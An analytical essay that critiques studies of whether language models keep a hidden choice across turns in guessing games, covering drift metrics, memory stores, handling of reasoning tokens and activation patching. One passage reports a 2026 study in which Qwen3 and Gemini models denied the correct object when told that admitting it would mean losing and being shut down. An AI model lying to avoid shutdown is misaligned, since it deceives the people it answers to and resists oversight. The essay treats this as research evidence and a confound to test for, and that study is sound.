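The drift rate is 1/3, and the average divergence is 0.35. The model makes no mistakes, and all three answers are true of 73. It initially gives 37 because that is the most likely single number. It then answers that the number is above 50 because 73 and 85 have a combined probability of 60%.

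The two measures can disagree. If two objects have probabilities of 51% and 49% and then swap, the drift rate counts a full change, while the divergence is less than 0.001. In the second turn of the example, the probabilities change a great deal but the named number stays the same.

### How often the named object changed

The table gives the average drift rate, the average KL divergence and the share of games in which the answers contradicted each other. A dash means the paper does not report the divergence.

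| Model | Numbers: drift | KL | Contradiction | Entities: drift | KL | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0.66 | 0% | 23% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 (ByteDance) | 17% | 0.99 | 43% | 11% | 0.17 | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | – | 0% | 11% | – | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 0.62 | 81% | 38% | 0.09 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | – | 29% | 27% | – | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | – | 0% | 12% | – | 3% |
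| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | – | 0% | 33% | – | 2% |

The answer changed at least once in nearly every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number after every turn of every number game, but in the entity game it changed its answer after only 12% of turns.

Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models drift more in the number game because they overthink a simple task. Claude is an exception in that game. In the entity game, reasoning raised Claude's drift, lowered DeepSeek's and left Seed's about the same. A reasoning model could also drift because it picks a new object in its hidden reasoning at each side question, and that reasoning disappears with the branch.

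The scores rest on few games. For most models, the percentages are consistent with totals of 21 number games and 41 entity games. Many of these games also share their opening turns, because Luo and colleagues generated them as a tree, splitting one branch into three at each level. Each split adds two branches, so a single tree has 21 branches after 10 splits and 41 after 20, matching those totals. A model's whole score in the number game may therefore come from one list of ten numbers. If so, Claude's 100% would reflect its performance on that list more than on number games in general.

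The scores in the contradiction columns count games with a contradiction, so lower is better. The paper defines the measure the opposite way, as counting games with *no* contradiction, but an arrow in its results table marks low scores as better. The judge's instructions, printed in the appendix, require a verdict of "consistent" or "inconsistent" but don't specify which verdict the score counts. The arrow is right, because Luo and colleagues describe the fall in DeepSeek's number-game score from 81% to 29% with reasoning as fewer violations.

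The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, instructed to treat unclear cases as potential inconsistencies. Luo and colleagues say this follows *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, although that benchmark checks the answers with a rule-based program. Their judge looks for answers that conflict with each other or imply a number outside the range, but its criteria don't mention answers that fit only a number missing from the list. If the answers leave 44 as the only possibility and 44 is not among the ten numbers, the tested model has failed, but the judge may well mark the game as consistent.

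### What deferred choice predicts

GPT-4o changed its named number after 43% of turns, and the judge found no contradiction in any of its games. Luo and colleagues call this "implicit inconsistency", meaning that the model drifts away from its original target while its answers still look coherent. But the model in the invented example behaves the same way, though it never had an original target. When a model defers its choice, each answer rules out some objects, and if the most likely object is ruled out, another takes its place.

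Deferred choice also predicts that the named object will change in almost every game. Suppose there are eight equally likely objects, each answer halves the list, and the model picks an object at random from those that remain, once before the first answer and again after each one. The named object changes after the first, second and third answers with probabilities 7/8, 3/4 and 1/2, and then it can't change again because only one object is left. The probability of a game with no change is 1/64.

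The drift rate in this example depends on how long the game lasts. The model makes 2.125 changes on average, which gives a drift rate of 71% in a game of three turns and 21% in a game of ten. Game length can differ between models. In the Twenty Questions task of *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, GPT-4o's games averaged 15.1 turns, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only about 6. Drift rates for two models are therefore hard to compare without knowing how long their games lasted.

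Luo and colleagues report one total for all changes in the model's number, but it would help to count forced and unforced changes separately. A change is forced if the model named 37 and then said its number was above 50, and unforced if 37 still fit all the answers. A model that correctly defers its choice needs to make only forced changes, while one that stores a number and reads it back reliably makes neither kind.

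The KL divergence gives a sharper test of whether a model defers *correctly*. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's own distribution gives to the answer it is about to make. The answer removes the objects that don't fit and multiplies the probability of every remaining object by $1/q$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})=\sum_i P_t(i)\,\ln\frac{1}{q}=-\ln q.$$

At temperature 0, the model gives the more likely of the two answers, so $q$ is at least 1/2 and the divergence is at most $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ at any turn.

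In the table, GPT-4o's average in the entity game (0.75) and Seed-1.6's in the number game (0.99) are above this limit. GPT-4o's average in the number game (0.66) is just below it, but to average that much, nearly every question would have to split the probability evenly, even at the end of the game. The probabilities in these games moved more than the answers required. Luo and colleagues don't make this comparison, which assumes that they used natural logarithms.

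Claude's changes in the number game don't fit correct deferral either. According to the judge's instructions, the guesser knows only that the number is from 0 to 99, so it needs six or seven questions to find it by halving the range. But the list has only ten numbers, so usually just one of them still fits the answers during the last question or two. A model that kept track of its answers would name that number each time. Unless the games ended early, Claude must have named numbers that its own answers had ruled out.

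DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the opposite pattern in the entity game. It changed its named entity after 38% of turns, but its average divergence was only 0.09. Even if all the divergence came from those turns, it would average only about 0.24 there, while a switch from 95% on one entity to 95% on another would give about 4.9. DeepSeek seems to have given several entities similar probabilities, so small shifts were enough to change which one was most likely.

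Missing values could distort a repeat of this measurement. The services reported only the 20 most likely tokens, and Luo and colleagues gave any index outside those 20 a log probability of −9999. If such an index then had a probability of 1% at the next turn, it would add about 100 to the divergence. The published averages are so low that this is very unlikely to have happened, unless the software left such cases out. Giving every index a probability of at least 0.1% would avoid the problem.

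### Does the side question read a belief?

Luo and colleagues treat the probabilities in the side branch as the model's "internal belief state". But the question assumes that the model has selected an object, and the only permitted reply is an index. A model that hasn't selected one must still give an index, and may produce it on the spot. It may also favor an index for reasons unrelated to the object, such as its place in the list or a general bias toward the digit 7. A tester could check for this kind of bias by repeating the game with the list in a different order.

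The reply would count as a belief if it predicted the model's other answers. A tester could open two more branches from the same point, ask "Is it 73?" in one and a question about some property of 73 in the other, and see whether the answers match the index the model named. The published results don't include such a check. There is reason to doubt that the answers would match well, since GPT-OSS 20B usually denied the illness it kept revealing in the patient game of Baldelli and colleagues.

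The changes are still good evidence against a choice made at the start, because a number the model had settled on while reading the opening text would be available at every later turn. A model might store a number and be unable to report it, but the models in Shkolnikov's control had almost no trouble reporting a written one. Luo and colleagues say in their abstract that models keep a target when it is in their context, but neither of their results tables has a row for that condition.

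So the side question is more useful for ruling out a stored choice than for revealing what the model has instead.

### Training a model to name the same number

Luo and colleagues then tried to reduce drift by further training. They chose Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, and trained it for one pass over 1,009 number games in which the answers didn't contradict each other. The training minimized a loss with two parts:

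$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{\text{initial}})+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\right].$$

The first part penalizes the model when its probabilities after turn $t$ differ from those in its first side branch. The second, the cross-entropy loss, rewards it for answering the side questions as they are answered in the training games. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two parts, and setting either weight to 0 removes the corresponding part.

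| Training | Drift rate | Games with a change | KL divergence | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 3.30 | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 32% | 76% | 0.47 | 14% |
| KL only | 14% | 95% | 1.41 | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 1.46 | 95% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL part improves persistence and that cross-entropy alone fails. The drift rate supports this conclusion, falling from 37% to 14% with the KL part but only to 32% without it. But cross-entropy alone did best on the other three measures and nearly eliminated the contradictions.

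With KL training alone, the model named the same number from turn to turn much more often, but its answers contradicted each other in every game. No number fits two contradictory answers, so at least one answer in each game was false of whatever number the model named. The more stable reply in the side branch therefore wasn't controlling the answers in the game.

This outcome is less surprising given that neither part of the loss uses the yes-or-no answers. A model that replied "7" to every side question with complete certainty would have a drift rate of 0 and a KL penalty of 0, whatever it told the guesser. If the first distribution is spread over several numbers, the KL part penalizes the model for updating it, even when an answer has just ruled some of them out.

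### Up to 250 comparisons

Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to imagine an object and then, in the same conversation, asked up to 250 questions comparing it with the 60 objects in their rankings. For each question, they picked a property at random and then an object from the ranking for that property, as in "Is the object heavier than an elephant?" A game ended as soon as the model contradicted itself, for example by answering that its object was larger than a car and smaller than a soccer ball. The model passed if it answered all 250 questions without a contradiction.

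GPT-4o mini passed none of its 200 games. GPT-4o passed 27, or 13.5%. GPT-4o mini's first contradiction most often came after 20 to 30 questions, and GPT-4o's after 30 to 40.

Huang and colleagues reason that a person with an object in mind only has to compare that object with the elephant and can forget the earlier answers. A model without an object has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the conversation grows. They conclude that success in this game depends on how well a model handles long text and that neither model keeps an imagined object in working memory.

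In a game of 250 questions, though, even a player who has an object and judges 99% of the comparisons correctly will finish without a mistake only 8% of the time ($0.99^{250}\approx0.081$). Not every mistake produces a contradiction, but many will, because the questions cover the same objects repeatedly. With 60 objects and two directions for each comparison, there are only 120 different questions, so at least 130 of the 250 must be repeats.

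Models do much better when the game is short and they are given the facts they need. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, the model sees the word list and the categories for each word, and it answers at most 20 questions before a final guess. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of these games, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2% and the cheaper Flash-Lite in 82.5%. These scores don't show that the Gemini models had a word in mind, because a model that put off choosing a word but kept its answers consistent with at least one word on the list would score 100%.

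### Naming the object

Huang and colleagues also ran controls with GPT-4o. In one, they put the correct rankings at the start of the prompt. In another, they told the model with every question which object it was considering. A third combined the two. The last two columns of the table show how many games ended with a contradiction about length or density.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Games passed, out of 200 | Share | Failed on length | Failed on density |
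|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 13.5% | 57 | 27 |
| Rankings | 6 | 3.0% | 60 | 37 |
| Object named | 42 | 21.0% | 21 | 55 |
| Both | 55 | 27.5% | 34 | 46 |

GPT-4o still failed 145 of 200 games when every question named the object and the prompt included the rankings, so those failures can't come from GPT-4o lacking an object. It failed 173 games without this help. Most of the failures in the original game would therefore probably have happened even if GPT-4o had held an object as reliably as if it were written in each question.

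Without the rankings, naming the object raised the pass rate from 13.5% to 21%, a difference only just larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Huang and colleagues say that naming the object "substantially reduces errors" by turning a problem about long text into one about short text. If the length of the text were the whole difficulty, naming the object should have removed nearly all the contradictions.

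When the prompt included the rankings, naming the object made a much clearer difference, raising the pass rate from 3% to 27.5%. This is the experiment's best evidence that GPT-4o had no object of its own that it could use as well as a named one. The evidence is still indirect, because the name appeared right beside each question, where it is easiest to use. A closer comparison would name the object once, in the opening text.

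The rankings are of limited help because each of the 60 objects appears in only one of them. The cat is in the weight ranking, so the model can look up that it is lighter than a bicycle, but not whether it is denser than water or harder than a rubber eraser. If the properties come up equally often, about four questions in five will be about a property for which the named object isn't ranked. A model can keep track of its object and still give conflicting answers to such questions.

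The properties on which GPT-4o failed support the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues named the object without giving the rankings, failures on length fell from 57 to 21, while failures on density rose from 27 to 55. Knowing that an object is a guitar or a refrigerator makes its length easy to judge, but not its density. Part of the increase may also occur because each game ends at its first contradiction, so a game that no longer fails on length has more chances to fail on density.

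The rankings alone made GPT-4o worse, and Huang and colleagues don't explain why. They take the result as a sign that missing knowledge isn't the problem. But rankings are of little use when the model has no specific object to look up, so this control can't rule out factual mistakes.

The game would be a better test with a number from 1 to 1,000 and questions such as "Is it greater than 640?" The model would rarely get such a comparison wrong when it knew the number, so it would pass the control in almost every game, and failures in the main test would then be evidence that it hadn't kept its number fixed. The scorer would also need a rule for questions that compare the object with itself. If the object is a cat, the correct answer is "no" both to "Is it heavier than a cat?" and to "Is it lighter than a cat?", but a program that reads "not heavier" as "lighter" would count those answers as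 a contradiction.

### Later models

All of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Huang and colleagues played the comparison game with only two OpenAI models, both from the summer of 2024, and the newest models Luo and colleagues tested date from 2025. Neither game appears to have a published run on a model released in 2026.

The closest results for other models come from shorter games. In the Hangman tests by Baldelli and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B did badly no matter where the conversation split, which suggests that it never had a fixed word, rather than that it lost one during the game.

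In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) played a version of Twenty Questions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. The model chose from a list of three to five objects, such as a spoon, a fork and a knife. They repeated each game with the list in every possible order. After a few questions about properties, they branched the conversation and asked about each remaining object in a separate branch. Under neutral instructions, no model denied all the remaining objects.

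That result is weak evidence about a hidden choice, because every reply had to include a field with the selected object, so the model could read its choice in its own earlier replies. The score also counts a game as a failure only if the model denies every candidate. A model that said yes to two objects, or wrote a different object in the field at each turn, would get a perfect score.

The same experiment does show that a model can deny the right object even when it has that object in writing. Under the instructions for another version, the model would lose and be shut down if it said yes to the right object. Qwen3-235B denied every candidate in 42% of these games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. A model that says no to everything may therefore be following an incentive in its instructions, and the tester has to rule that out before concluding that the object is missing.

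Some commercial models no longer accept a temperature of 0 or report token probabilities. To repeat the study by Luo and colleagues on these models, a tester would have to ask the side question many times after every turn and estimate the probability of each index from the replies.

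## Giving the model a place to keep the object

Any test of a hidden choice needs a control condition that the model can pass, with the same questions and scoring but with the object stored where the model can read it. If the model passes with the store and fails without it, the missing record explains the difference. If it fails in both conditions, the questions may be too hard, or the model may have a habit such as denying every guess. Such a control showed that GPT-4o contradicted itself in most of its comparison games even when every question named the object.

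In most of the controls so far, the tester supplied the object. Letting the model choose its own object and then store it is closer to the real game.

### Writing the object in code

The simplest place to keep the object is the conversation itself. In *The Stateless AI Guessing Game*, Andrew Mayne has the model write its object "in base 10", which presumably means the decimal codes that computers use for letters, so "tiger" becomes 116 105 103 101 114. He also had the model name an animal in a language he couldn't read, such as Hindi or Japanese. Both methods keep the object in the transcript for every later turn and use only a few tokens.

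The code is needed only to hide the object from a human player, who could break it with a translation app. When a program asks the questions, the model can write its object in plain words. Plain words make a cleaner control, because a model that misreads its own code will give wrong answers even though it stored the object. A tester who needs a code should first ask the model to decode it in a separate branch of the conversation.

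In the hangman game that Baldelli and colleagues printed, Gemini 3 offered to restart and show a *hash* of the word, a code that is easy to compute from the word but practically impossible to reverse. The player could then check at the end that the word hadn't changed. But the model couldn't recover the word from the hash either, so it would still have no record of the word at the next turn. A hash also hides a number from 1 to 100 poorly, since a player can compute all 100 hashes and compare them with the one shown.

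A clue the model announces can also be mistaken for a stored copy of its choice. In *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, Hoza (2025) had four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, pick a number between 100 and 1000, apply simple arithmetic to it and announce only the result. After as many as 9 yes-or-no questions (11 for GPT-3.5), the model had to reveal both the number and the arithmetic. Success did not drop sharply as the number of questions grew, and Hoza concludes that the models are resilient.

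The announced result hardly restricts the number, however. In the paper's example, the model announces 1560. The rules allow addition, so any number in the range can lead to 1560 if the model adds the right amount, and a model can pick its number at the very end. The model also contradicts itself in this example, saying that the first digit of its number is even and then revealing that it multiplied 390 by 4. Whether this game counts as a success depends on which of the paper's definitions applies. The abstract requires the number to agree with the earlier answers, while the design section requires only that the arithmetic reproduce the announced result. If the arithmetic were fixed in advance, for example as "multiply by 7 and add 11", only one number could produce the announced result.

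### Keeping the reasoning or a private note

Baldelli and colleagues ran the same branching test on their four open-weight models with two kinds of private memory. In one condition, the software kept all the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and showed it to the model again. In the others, the model had a short private note with sections for its goals, facts and current observations.

They tried two ways of updating the note. In the *workflow* version, the program calls the model a second time after every reply, only to revise the note. This second call receives the old note, the conversation, the reply and the hidden reasoning behind it, so the model can copy the secret word into the note before the software deletes the reasoning. In the *autonomous* version, the model has tools for editing the note and chooses when to use them. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model passed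 when every update replaced the whole note.

| Model | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: workflow note | Hangman: autonomous note | Patient: reasoning kept | Patient: workflow note | Patient: autonomous note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 76% | 50% | 66% | 70% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 82% | 98% | 72% | 54% | 96% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 100% | 78% | 82% | 56% | 26% |

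Without a store, no model passed more than 12% of its Hangman games, and equal guessing passes at most about 8%. The models scored 82% to 98% with all their reasoning kept, and 76% to 100% with a workflow note. They can therefore play Hangman consistently, so the difficulty of the questions does not explain their failures without a store.

The individual percentages are less precise than they look. When Baldelli and colleagues reran Hangman with GPT-OSS 120B at four branching points, the model passed 94% to 100% of games when its reasoning was kept. The main table gives 82% for the same model and game at one of those points. A gap this large could arise by chance in samples of 50.

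The patient game is harder to interpret because scores with a workflow note range from 18% to 96%. Qwen3 32B did badly with every kind of store, mostly because it often revealed its illness, which counts as a failure even if the illness never changes. A tester could separate secrecy from consistency by also reporting how often the model kept the same illness in the games where it revealed it.

GPT-OSS 120B passed 54% of its patient games with all its reasoning kept, 50% with the memory system Mem0, and 96% with a workflow note. It may have done better with the note because a note names one illness, while old reasoning may discuss several before the model settles on one.

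A model that has a notepad may not write in it. Qwen3 32B passed 92% of its Hangman games when the workflow forced an update after every reply, but 12% when the model decided whether to update. The editing method also matters. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 76% to 30% in Hangman when the workflow required small edits to the note instead of a full replacement, while Qwen3 235B scored 100% either way. If a model fails with a notepad, the tester should check whether the note ever contained the object.

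### Systems that search the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues also tested four memory systems that save and retrieve material from earlier in the conversation: Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS. In Hangman, the models passed between 0% and 14% of games with these systems, about the same as with no memory.

Mem0 and A-Mem could not retrieve the secret word because it had never appeared in the conversation. In one game, Mem0's printed notes recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter "h" and that the game allowed six lives. A-Mem had retrieved the rules and the earlier guesses. The private notes from two other games with the same model, GPT-OSS 120B, contain the secret words "planet" and "puzzle".

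The patient scores varied more, perhaps because the retrieved text made some illnesses more likely to come up. GPT-OSS 120B scored between 2% with MemoryOS and 50% with Mem0, while no other model scored above 28% with any of the four systems.

### What the stores cost

Keeping all the reasoning takes a lot of computation because the model has to read it again at every turn. Baldelli and colleagues measured how many tokens each method added to the model's input beyond the visible conversation. Keeping the reasoning added about ten times as many tokens as the other methods, and the total grew quickly as the game went on. The private notes usually stayed below 100 tokens.

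This measure makes the workflow look better than it is, because it leaves out the extra call after each reply. In that call, the model reads the conversation again, along with the latest reasoning, and writes the new note. The workflow still avoids carrying all the old reasoning into every later turn, which matters most in long games.

### The number trick

Huang and colleagues used a magician's routine to test whether models can change a hidden state as well as keep it. The model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions that shuffle and discard them. The last number left must match one the model set aside earlier.

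| Instruction | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 4 9 2 7 |
| Repeat them in the same order | 4 9 2 7 4 9 2 7 |
| Move the first number to the end | 9 2 7 4 9 2 7 4 |
| Put the first three somewhere in the middle | 4 9 9 2 7 2 7 4 |
| Set the first number aside | 9 9 2 7 2 7 4 (set aside: 4) |
| Put the first two somewhere in the middle | 2 7 9 9 2 7 4 |
| Throw away the first two | 9 9 2 7 4 |
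| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 2 7 4 9 9 |
| Remove the second number and move the first to the end, four times | 4 |

The trick works because repeating the list puts a second copy of every number four places away from the first. Moving the first three numbers into the middle then leaves two copies of the same number, one at the front and one at the end. The model sets the front one aside, and the remaining steps never discard the one at the end. Some quantities vary at random from game to game, but the two numbers match each other regardless of which numbers the model started with.

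The tester scripted all the model's replies up to the last question, which asked for both the remaining number and the one set aside. Each model played 150 times. When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they gave matching numbers in 0% to 26% of games, and LLaMA 3.1 405B had the highest rate. Most models matched less often than two independent random picks from 1 to 10, which would match 10% of the time. They may tend to give two different numbers when asked for two.

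GPT-4.1 has no score because it often replied that it lacked the numbers it needed. That reply was arguably the most accurate in the experiment, although Huang and colleagues treat it as a mistaken refusal. No numbers had appeared in the conversation, and the tester, not the model, had written the lines claiming that the model had some.

Reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 gave matching numbers in all 150 games, o3-mini in 96.7% and QwQ-32B in 90%, but o1-mini did so in only 50% and o4-mini in 36%. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps gave matching numbers in 3% to 33% of games.

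These scores show that some models can carry out the routine in writing, but not that they kept four numbers from one turn to the next. Because the replies were scripted, a model had no chance to reason until the last question, when it could pick any four numbers and work through the whole routine at once. A model can also answer correctly by skipping the routine and naming the same number twice, and about two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number 7.

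To test whether the number persists, the tester could start one branch right after the model sets a number aside and another at the end of the conversation, then ask for the number set aside in the first and the last number in the second. The model would also have to write its own replies, and the tester would have to keep its reasoning.

### An error in the first script

The first version of the paper reported very different results for the same reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.3%, QwQ-32B 30% and o3-mini only 2%. The number 7 accounted for 48 of R1's 59 correct answers.

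The script for that version had a counting error. After the model sets one number aside, seven are left, and it then discards one, two or three of them. If it discards $c$ numbers, $7-c$ remain, but the scripted reply gave the count as $8-c$. The script then called for $7-c$ rounds of elimination, one more than the $6-c$ needed to leave a single number.

The wording of each round was also a problem, because it told the model to move the first number to the end and *then* remove the second. Applied literally to the list 2 7 4 9 9 in the example, this gives 7 4 9 9 2 and then removes the 4, which is the number that should remain. The same error occurs for every permitted value of $c$. A model that started with four different numbers and followed these instructions exactly would therefore end with two numbers that don't match, and the scorer would mark it wrong.

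The corrected script removes the second number first and uses the right counts. With this script, o3-mini's correct games rose from 3 to 145, and R1's from 59 to 150. Models that answered without written reasoning changed much less, as you would expect if they weren't following the steps in either version. A short program that runs the instructions on random lists would have caught the error. Testers should check scripted replies the same way, because the model receives them as its own words and may try to reconcile them with its calculations.

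### What commercial services do with earlier reasoning

Whether a commercial model can keep a hidden choice in its reasoning varies by company and model. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, reasoning from earlier turns stays in the model's input for Claude Opus 4.5 and all models numbered 4.6 or higher, but is removed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. So when Sonnet 4.5 hosted hangman for Baldelli and colleagues in November 2025, it could not have read on later turns a secret word it had written in its reasoning on the first.

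Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model produces some. Current Claude models decide whether a request needs reasoning, and Anthropic's *Thinking* notes that the response contains no reasoning block when the model skips it. Models are more likely to skip it at "medium" effort, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists as the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. "Think of a number and say Ready" is simple enough that it might not trigger any reasoning. A tester should therefore set a higher effort level, tell the model to make its choice while reasoning, and check that the first reply includes a reasoning block. The block doesn't prove that the model named a number in it, because Anthropic encrypts the full text and shows developers a summary at most.

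A developer has to send these blocks back unchanged at every turn. On some models, Anthropic also checks that nothing before a block has changed, according to its help article *Preserved thinking*. By December 2026, this check covered every developer account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covered only accounts created since 31 August 2026. The Claude app and Claude Code manage the blocks for their users.

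Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* allows developers to add messages to the end of a conversation and remove reasoning blocks from its start. A tester can so send the same visible conversation and question twice, once with the reasoning block from the first turn and once without it. If the answers fit a single number only when the block is included, the model was keeping the number in its reasoning.

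Other laboratories may have trouble repeating such a test from a shared transcript. On the two 5.2 models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can read it. If any other account sends the block, the service drops it and answers without reporting an error. A laboratory repeating the test would then be running the condition without a store and might not notice.

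OpenAI used to discard reasoning tokens after each turn, as described in its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which names o3 and o4-mini. In the thread *Responses API Context Management* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the company's statement that reasoning from an older turn doesn't reach the model even if the developer includes it. An exception applies while the model is waiting for the result of a tool it has called.

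OpenAI's sample code is easy to misread. The GPT-5.5 example in *Conversation state* adds the reasoning to the history for the next request, but GPT-5.5, like other models before GPT-5.6, drops that reasoning after the turn.

The evidence on Google is older. In November 2025, Gemini 3 switched from "GALAXY" to "JUNGLE" in the Gemini app, which suggests that the app had dropped the earlier reasoning. Google may have changed this since.

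The table gives the results these rules would predict in a branched test with reasoning on. They are predictions, not measurements.

| Model or product | Reasoning from earlier turns | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | removed | fails unless it has a fixed favourite |
| Claude Opus 4.5, and models numbered 4.6 or higher | kept | passes if it names an object in its first reasoning |
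| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | dropped after the turn | fails unless it has a fixed favourite |
| GPT-5.6 | available by default | passes if it names an object in its first reasoning |
| Gemini 3 app, November 2025 | apparently dropped | fails unless it has a fixed favourite |

### Commitment or reading one's own notes

Huang and colleagues don't count success with written reasoning as real persistence. They call it an "architectural bypass" because it turns a problem about internal state into one about reading text. They compare it to a calculator, which makes arithmetic trivial, but schools still test whether pupils can do sums without one. Baldelli and colleagues see the private note as the part chat systems are missing. They think a model that can produce a private plan or secret also needs somewhere to keep it.

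They answer different questions. A medical student who practises on a simulated patient needs the illness to stay the same, and a note achieves that at least as well as a silent memory would. Using a note is also a more direct remedy than training a model to drift less. But passing a test with a note is no evidence that a model can hold a choice it hasn't written down.

By the definition used here, a model that reads its object back from a private note has a stored commitment, like a person who writes 37 on a slip of paper and checks it before each answer. Unlike a fixed favourite, the word in the note can differ between two games with the same visible text.

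A high pass rate doesn't prove that the model is reading the note in any particular game, but a tester can check by changing the note. Suppose the note contains "planet", the board shows six blanks, and the player has wrongly guessed an S. "Puzzle" fits the board equally well, so the tester can replace "planet" with "puzzle" and ask about each word in a separate branch of the conversation. If the model now confirms "puzzle" and denies "planet", the note is controlling its answers. If it still confirms "planet", it is getting the word from somewhere else, most likely from a tendency to pick that word. This test works when the tester's own software stores the note, but not with Claude's encrypted reasoning, because the tester can remove a block of it but can't rewrite one.

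## Looking for a hidden choice inside the model

A tester can check whether a private note controls the model's answers by changing "planet" to "puzzle" in the note. If the choice exists only in the model's activations, a tester who can read and alter them can try the same swap there.

Asking questions can't replace this test, because a model with a fixed favourite can answer them just like one with a stored commitment. If one model picks a tiger while processing "I have chosen one" and stores that choice, and another stores no choice but picks the tiger again at each question, both say yes to "Does it have stripes?" in every branch.

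To demonstrate a hidden choice, a tester has to show that the model's activations at "I have chosen one" contain information about a particular object and that its later answers depend on that information. If so, replacing it with information about another object should change the answers to fit the new object.

### Reading and replacing an activation

At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from these numbers, such as which animal the model will name later. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that a successful probe shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers turn to *activation patching*, in which they run the model on two texts, copy an activation from one run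 into the other, and see whether the output changes.

Here is how the two methods could work in a guessing game. The combination is original to this analysis.

1. Write several hundred openings that differ in wording or in the order of the listed animals. They have to differ because a silent choice can't vary while the text stays the same. Save the model's claim to have chosen, and ask for the animal in a side branch.
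2. Train a probe to predict the named animal from the activations at the end of the claim, and test it on openings it hasn't seen.
3. Take one opening that leads to a tiger and another that leads to a horse. Copy the horse activation into the tiger game at the end of the claim, leave the text alone, and ask about the animal in separate branches.
4. Repeat the measurements with controls that should have no effect.

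The probe needs a control because models have favourites. If the model names a tiger after 60% of the openings, a probe that always predicts "tiger" is right 60% of the time without reading anything. *Inside the Loop* (2026) deals with this by training a second probe on shuffled labels and subtracting its accuracy:

$$S=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

A high value of $S$ doesn't prove that the model has already chosen. Suppose the model tends to name the third animal on the list, but picks it only when the player asks. The activations at the end of the claim carry information about the list, so a probe could learn to pick out the third animal and predict the reveal.

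Replacing the whole activation has a similar drawback, since it also brings over information about the wording and list of the other opening. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, replaces only the part that the probe reads. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 that separates tigers from horses, the new activation is

$$h'=h_{\text{tiger}}+\left(u\cdot h_{\text{horse}}-u\cdot h_{\text{tiger}}\right)u.$$

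Any large enough disturbance may change an answer, so the tester should also test a random change of the same size. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses this control and a second one, which replaces an activation with itself and should change nothing. It picks the layer and position on 128 calibration questions and runs the test on 512 others. Without separate questions, a tester who tries many layers will find one that works by luck.

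Where the tester measures the effect also matters. According to *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), a probe's output moves almost automatically when a researcher changes the probe's own input. Measuring at a later, unaltered token avoids this problem. In the guessing game, the tester can use the answers for this measurement.

A swap can also make a model answer as if it had chosen a horse when it had chosen nothing. The tester should therefore try the same swap in conversations where the model only acknowledges the list of animals. If its later answers follow the horse there too, the swap shows only that the model can read an animal from its activations. Removing the tiger pattern without replacing it is a useful second check. If the model was relying on that pattern, its answers should stop fitting a tiger.

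### Why a late choice is hard to use

In the LessWrong discussion of the temperature-0 number game, a reader pointed out that the layer where a choice forms limits what the model can do with it. Each layer attends to what earlier tokens had computed before that layer. If a model with 80 layers forms its choice in layer 60, a later token can first read it in layer 61. That leaves 20 layers to retrieve the animal, work out whether it has stripes and answer "yes" or "no". If the choice forms in layer 20, the model has 60 layers left.

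Copying the choice to another token doesn't help, because the copy is in a higher layer than the original. The model can bring the choice back to the first layer only by writing it down, which is how hidden reasoning gets around the limit. The reader expected that a model that picks its number in a late layer could name the number consistently but would fail at a complicated game of questions about it. Another reader replied that a model could in principle pick the number in an early layer, but that current training does little to encourage this.

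Some models further restrict what later tokens can read. Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it has 42 layers, but the top 18 reuse keys and values from lower layers instead of computing new ones. As *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* notes, later tokens therefore can't read information that first appears in layer 23 or above at an earlier token. If a probe finds the tiger only in layer 30 of this model, later answers can't use that representation.

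### Holding one word while writing another

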